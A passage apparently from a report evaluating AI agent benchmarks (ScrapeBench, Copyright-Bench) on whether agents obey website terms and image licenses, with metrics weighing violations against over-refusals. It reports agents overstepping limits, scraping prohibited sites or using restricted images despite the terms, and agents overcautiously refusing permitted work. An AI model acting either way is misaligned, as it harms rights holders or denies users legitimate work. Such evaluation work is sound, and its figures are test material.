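Imperial and colleagues looked for explanations in 1,260 violations under the first seven prompts. The agents had given a reason in 535. In 69.7% of those, they disregarded the terms and cited a robots.txt file that allowed scraping, and in 18.5% they misread the terms as allowing it. In fewer than 1%, they argued that the terms weren't binding. However, the agents gave no reason for more than half of the violations, and the reason a model gives may not be what drove its choice.

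Imperial and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label the sites' terms, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 97.9% of the time. When the same model acted as an agent with links to the policies, it opened robots.txt every time and the terms 82.8% of the time, but it complied on only 14.2% of the prohibited sites.

Part of the gap comes from the set-up. When labelling, GPT-5.2 received the full terms and detailed instructions on what counted as a prohibition. As an agent, it saw only the first 8,000 characters of any page, and some of the links led to the wrong page. Missing text doesn't explain the whole gap, because the agent complied on only 73.9% of sites even when the text was in its prompt. The agent also had a task to finish and had to think of checking for prohibitions itself, whereas the labeller was asked only to identify them.

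That favours asking the model the question separately and passing its answer to a gate. If the labels are about 98% accurate and the gate always applies them, the agent's compliance could be close to 98%. Imperial and colleagues did not test this combination. Compliance would also be lower in practice, because the researchers had to collect the terms of about 30% of the sites by hand after the sites' defences blocked their software.

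### What ScrapeBench counts as a violation

ScrapeBench counts a site as prohibited if either its robots.txt or its terms contain a prohibition. The benchmark therefore assumes that conflicting signals should be combined by deny-overrides. On 1,024 of the 1,626 prohibited sites, only the terms contain the prohibition. An agent whose operator had decided that robots.txt should govern would be marked down on all 1,024.

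This choice can't explain the near-zero scores. Robots.txt prohibits scraping on the other 602 sites, so an agent that followed only robots.txt would have complied on 37% of all the sites. None of the six agents came close to that rate under the neutral prompt. However, some of those files block only other companies' crawlers, so they did not apply to the test agent, which called itself AcademicResearchBot.

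ScrapeBench's labels for terms are also broad. A ban on copying or reproducing content counts as a ban on scraping, and so does a clause that requires prior consent. ScrapeBench would therefore score the company's fetch in the phone case as a violation even if the company had the publisher's written consent. Some of the agents that "misread" the terms may have interpreted a clause about republishing more narrowly than the benchmark defines it.

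The other label, "not explicitly prohibited", has a similar weakness. It means that nobody objected, which is only a weak permission, and 101 of the 269 sites had no terms at all. The benchmark also has no category for "could not find out". On the car rental site Budget, Claude found a permissive robots.txt but could not load the terms, so it declined, and ScrapeBench scored this as an over-refusal. On Microsoft's site, the link to the terms led to the recycling page. Claude noted that it could not verify the terms but fetched the page anyway, and ScrapeBench scored this as a violation. An agent that treats an unread source as a possible prohibition would have declined on both sites, and ScrapeBench would still have scored the Budget refusal as a mistake.

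Yu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a much narrower question, which was whether one "yes" from a customer can cover several changes announced together. The airline and the shop both require the customer's confirmation before any change. Without the gate, the airline agent's violation rate is 36.8% if one "yes" is enough and 66.3% if it isn't. They published the results under both readings, which is better practice than choosing one.

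### Copyright-Bench

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested what agents do with content once they have access to it. Each agent had to choose an image for a company's web page, merchandise or investor presentation. The collection held 100 public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service and 100 similar-looking ones from a commercial library. Agents could reliably tell them apart only by reading the copyright notice in the file's metadata.

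The table gives the share of runs in which the agent chose a restricted image, averaged over the three tasks, for five of the 11 models:

| | Neutral | "Respect copyright" | Hurried | "Don't worry about licenses" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 10% | 42% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 43% | 26% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 45% | 19% | 48% | 52% |
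| Llama-4-Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| Human participants | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |

Half of the images were restricted, so an agent that ignored copyright would choose a restricted one about half the time. Under the neutral prompt, the models did not do much better than that. The 176 human participants did no better than the best models until someone mentioned copyright, after which they made almost no mistakes. Each group had only about 15 people, so the participants' true error rate could be several points higher.

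In Copyright-Bench, all seven proprietary models were more careful when told to disregard the rules than when told nothing, while the four models with downloadable weights did worse. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 also became more careful in ScrapeBench, but Grok did not. A lawful image was always available in Copyright-Bench, so the extra caution had no downside and the benchmark can't measure over-refusal.

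Hui and colleagues examined 100 violations. In about 45, the agent never opened the metadata. In about 25, it opened the metadata but lost track of which image was restricted, or assumed that the company had bought the rights because the file was in the project folder. That assumption resembles the argument from the subscription in the phone case. It could be true, but the agent should have asked. The agent recognised the problem and put the user's wishes first in only about 10 of the violations.

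Both benchmarks tested models that their makers have since replaced. Hui and colleagues tested models available in December 2025, and Imperial and colleagues used a list from February 2026. Neither tested Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Newer models may comply more often, but we can't assume so, because most failures happened when agents didn't check the terms or disregarded what they had read, not because they couldn't understand the terms.

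### Scoring violations and over-refusals together

Judged by compliance alone, Claude's blanket refusal was the best result in ScrapeBench. A simple correction is to subtract the over-refusal rate from the compliance rate. An agent that always refuses, always fetches or tosses a coin then scores zero, and a perfect one scores 100. Applied to the published figures, this gives:

| | Compliance | Over-refusal | Difference |
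|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, policies pasted in | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 |
| Gemini, policies pasted in | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 |
| Claude, told only to comply | 40.1% | 16.4% | 23.7 |
| People, with legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 |
| Gemini, told only to comply | 26.8% | 12.6% | 14.2 |
| Gemini, told to ignore the policies | 41.6% | 27.7% | 13.9 |
| People, neutral | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
| Claude, told to ignore the policies | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 |

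The human participants did much worse by this measure, because they refused often but were not much more likely to refuse where scraping was prohibited.

The difference treats the two mistakes as equally bad and ignores how often each can occur. An operator who knows its agent's usual sites can do better by estimating the total harm:

```
p = share of sites that prohibit the act
h = harm of one violation, counting one over-refusal as 1

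harm per site  =  p × (1 − compliance) × h  +  (1 − p) × over-refusal
```

In ScrapeBench, where 86% of the sites prohibit scraping, Claude does less total harm when it refuses every request than when it has the policies pasted in, as long as a violation is about as harmful as an over-refusal. If only 10% of the sites prohibited scraping, a violation would have to be about 50 times as harmful as an over-refusal for blanket refusal to do less harm. A ranking of agents on popular websites may therefore be wrong for an operator whose agent mostly visits small shops.

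Violations also vary in seriousness. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, attach a penalty to each rule in a simulated driving task. Rolling past a stop sign carries a two-point penalty, and failing to stop for pedestrians carries a three-point penalty. A web benchmark could penalise an unauthorised purchase more than a single unauthorised page fetch. Tummala and Inclezan also let the agent use the penalties to choose the least bad violation in an emergency. An operator should keep the penalties out of a web agent's planning, or the agent may decide that ignoring a publisher's refusal is worth the penalty.

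For agents that do more than fetch pages, Yu and colleagues count "safe completions", runs in which the agent finishes the task without breaking a rule. At the shop, the gate appeared to lower the success rate slightly, from 52.4% to 50.2%. Safe completions rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, because many of the successes without the gate had involved a violation. Most of that gain disappears if one confirmation can cover several changes.

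None of these measures rewards an agent for finding out a missing fact. Testers could reward this with pairs of cases that differ in one fact. In the phone case, the subscription agreement would allow automated access in one version but not in the other. The agent can consult the agreement or ask the manager, and it passes the pair only if it fetches the review in the first version and not in the second. An agent that always obeyed the user or always refused would fail every pair.
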